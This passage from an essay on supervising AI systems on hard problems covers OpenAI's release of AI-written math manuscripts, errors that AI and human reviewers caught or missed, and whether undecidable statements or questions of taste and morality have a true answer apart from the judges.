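On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a far larger set of work for mathematicians to check, consisting of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of problems, according to Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026). OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

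OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. These 17 manuscripts make up about 2.4% of the release, but this figure counts only faults noticed by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

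Checking those results still depends on readers, who are slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant and only one with formal verification. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI had noted about an earlier set of problems that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without experts.

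AI reviewers can also miss serious errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI system that referees papers. In each of eleven OpenAI preprints, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake that the company's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture in geometry and repaired it after OSVerify found a major error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming system, found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. An AI reviewer of ordinary written proofs thus applies its own rule, which can differ from f* on hard proofs, as a human supervisor's can.

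Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on who reviews it, but outsiders can check it only if they have access to it. In late October, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind modern particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered it, so for now almost nobody else can find out whether it is valid.

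Answer keys that experts prepare in advance can also be wrong. For example, a key that marked all 50 *Annals* theorems as true would be wrong about at least seven of them as printed. A researcher who used such a key to estimate the disagreement rate δ would partly measure how often the supervisor disagrees with another fallible supervisor.

### Statements that the axioms leave open

For a small class of mathematical statements, the existence of f* is in dispute. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. In 1940, Kurt Gödel published a proof that the standard axioms of set theory can't refute it, and in 1963, Paul Cohen proved that they can't prove it either. (Both results assume that the axioms don't contradict one another.) Some mathematicians believe the hypothesis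 is still either true or false, while others believe it has no truth value until someone adds further axioms. A developer can avoid the dispute by asking whether the standard axioms prove the hypothesis, because the answer to that question is definitely no.

Other unprovable statements still have an answer. No computer program can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in natural numbers. Bastounis and colleagues use this theorem in their analysis of translation. For some of these equations, the axioms neither prove nor refute that a solution exists. Those equations have no solution, because anyone who had one could prove it exists by substituting it and doing the arithmetic. The truth is therefore fixed, but it cannot be proved from those axioms. Labeling a statement "false" merely because nobody has found a proof is a different rule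 from labeling it by whether it is true.

### When there may be no rule apart from the judges

Questions of taste and value raise a deeper doubt, because people dispute whether they have correct answers apart from what judges think. Suppose a hundred readers compare pairs of poems. For one pair, 98 prefer the same poem. For a harder pair, the readers split 55 to 45, and a second panel splits 40 to 60. Replacing the panel for a difficult sum can change s but not f*, while the poems may have no f* that is independent of the panel.

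One response is to define the better poem as the one that the panel prefers. Then s and f* are the same rule and δ is 0, however hard the choice, because the panel is right by definition. If the same panel judges both easy and hard pairs, moving from one to the other is covariate shift, but only trivially, because the supervisor is being compared with itself. If a different panel judges the hard pairs, the result is concept shift, and neither panel has a better claim to be right.

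Another response distinguishes the actual judges from better ones. In his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume argued that the joint verdict of experienced and unprejudiced critics sets the standard. On this view the actual judges can again be wrong, since a tired or careless panel may disagree with ideal critics. But people can describe ideal critics in different ways, and two descriptions might lead to the same verdict on every easy pair and opposite verdicts on hard ones. The easy labels would then not show which rule the model had learned or which rule it ought to learn.

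Moral realists hold that at least some questions of value have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If they are right, f* exists for those questions and the earlier analysis applies unchanged. In practice, though, moral questions have no accepted counterpart to counting beans or running a proof checker. Any label for a hard moral question comes from somebody's judgment, so researchers can't withhold a known answer and later use it to test which rule a model followed.

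The covariate-shift reading assumes that the same relation between problem and answer holds in both the easy set and the hard set. In arithmetic, the rules of addition fix that relation before anyone labels a problem. Agreement on easy questions of value doesn't establish such a relation, because people can agree for different reasons, and those reasons may lead them to different answers on hard questions.

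Many tasks combine both kinds of question. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct but complained that it taught them very little. A model that learned to write valid proofs from easy examples might also write valid proofs for hard problems without teaching its readers much, and only those readers can judge how much they learned.
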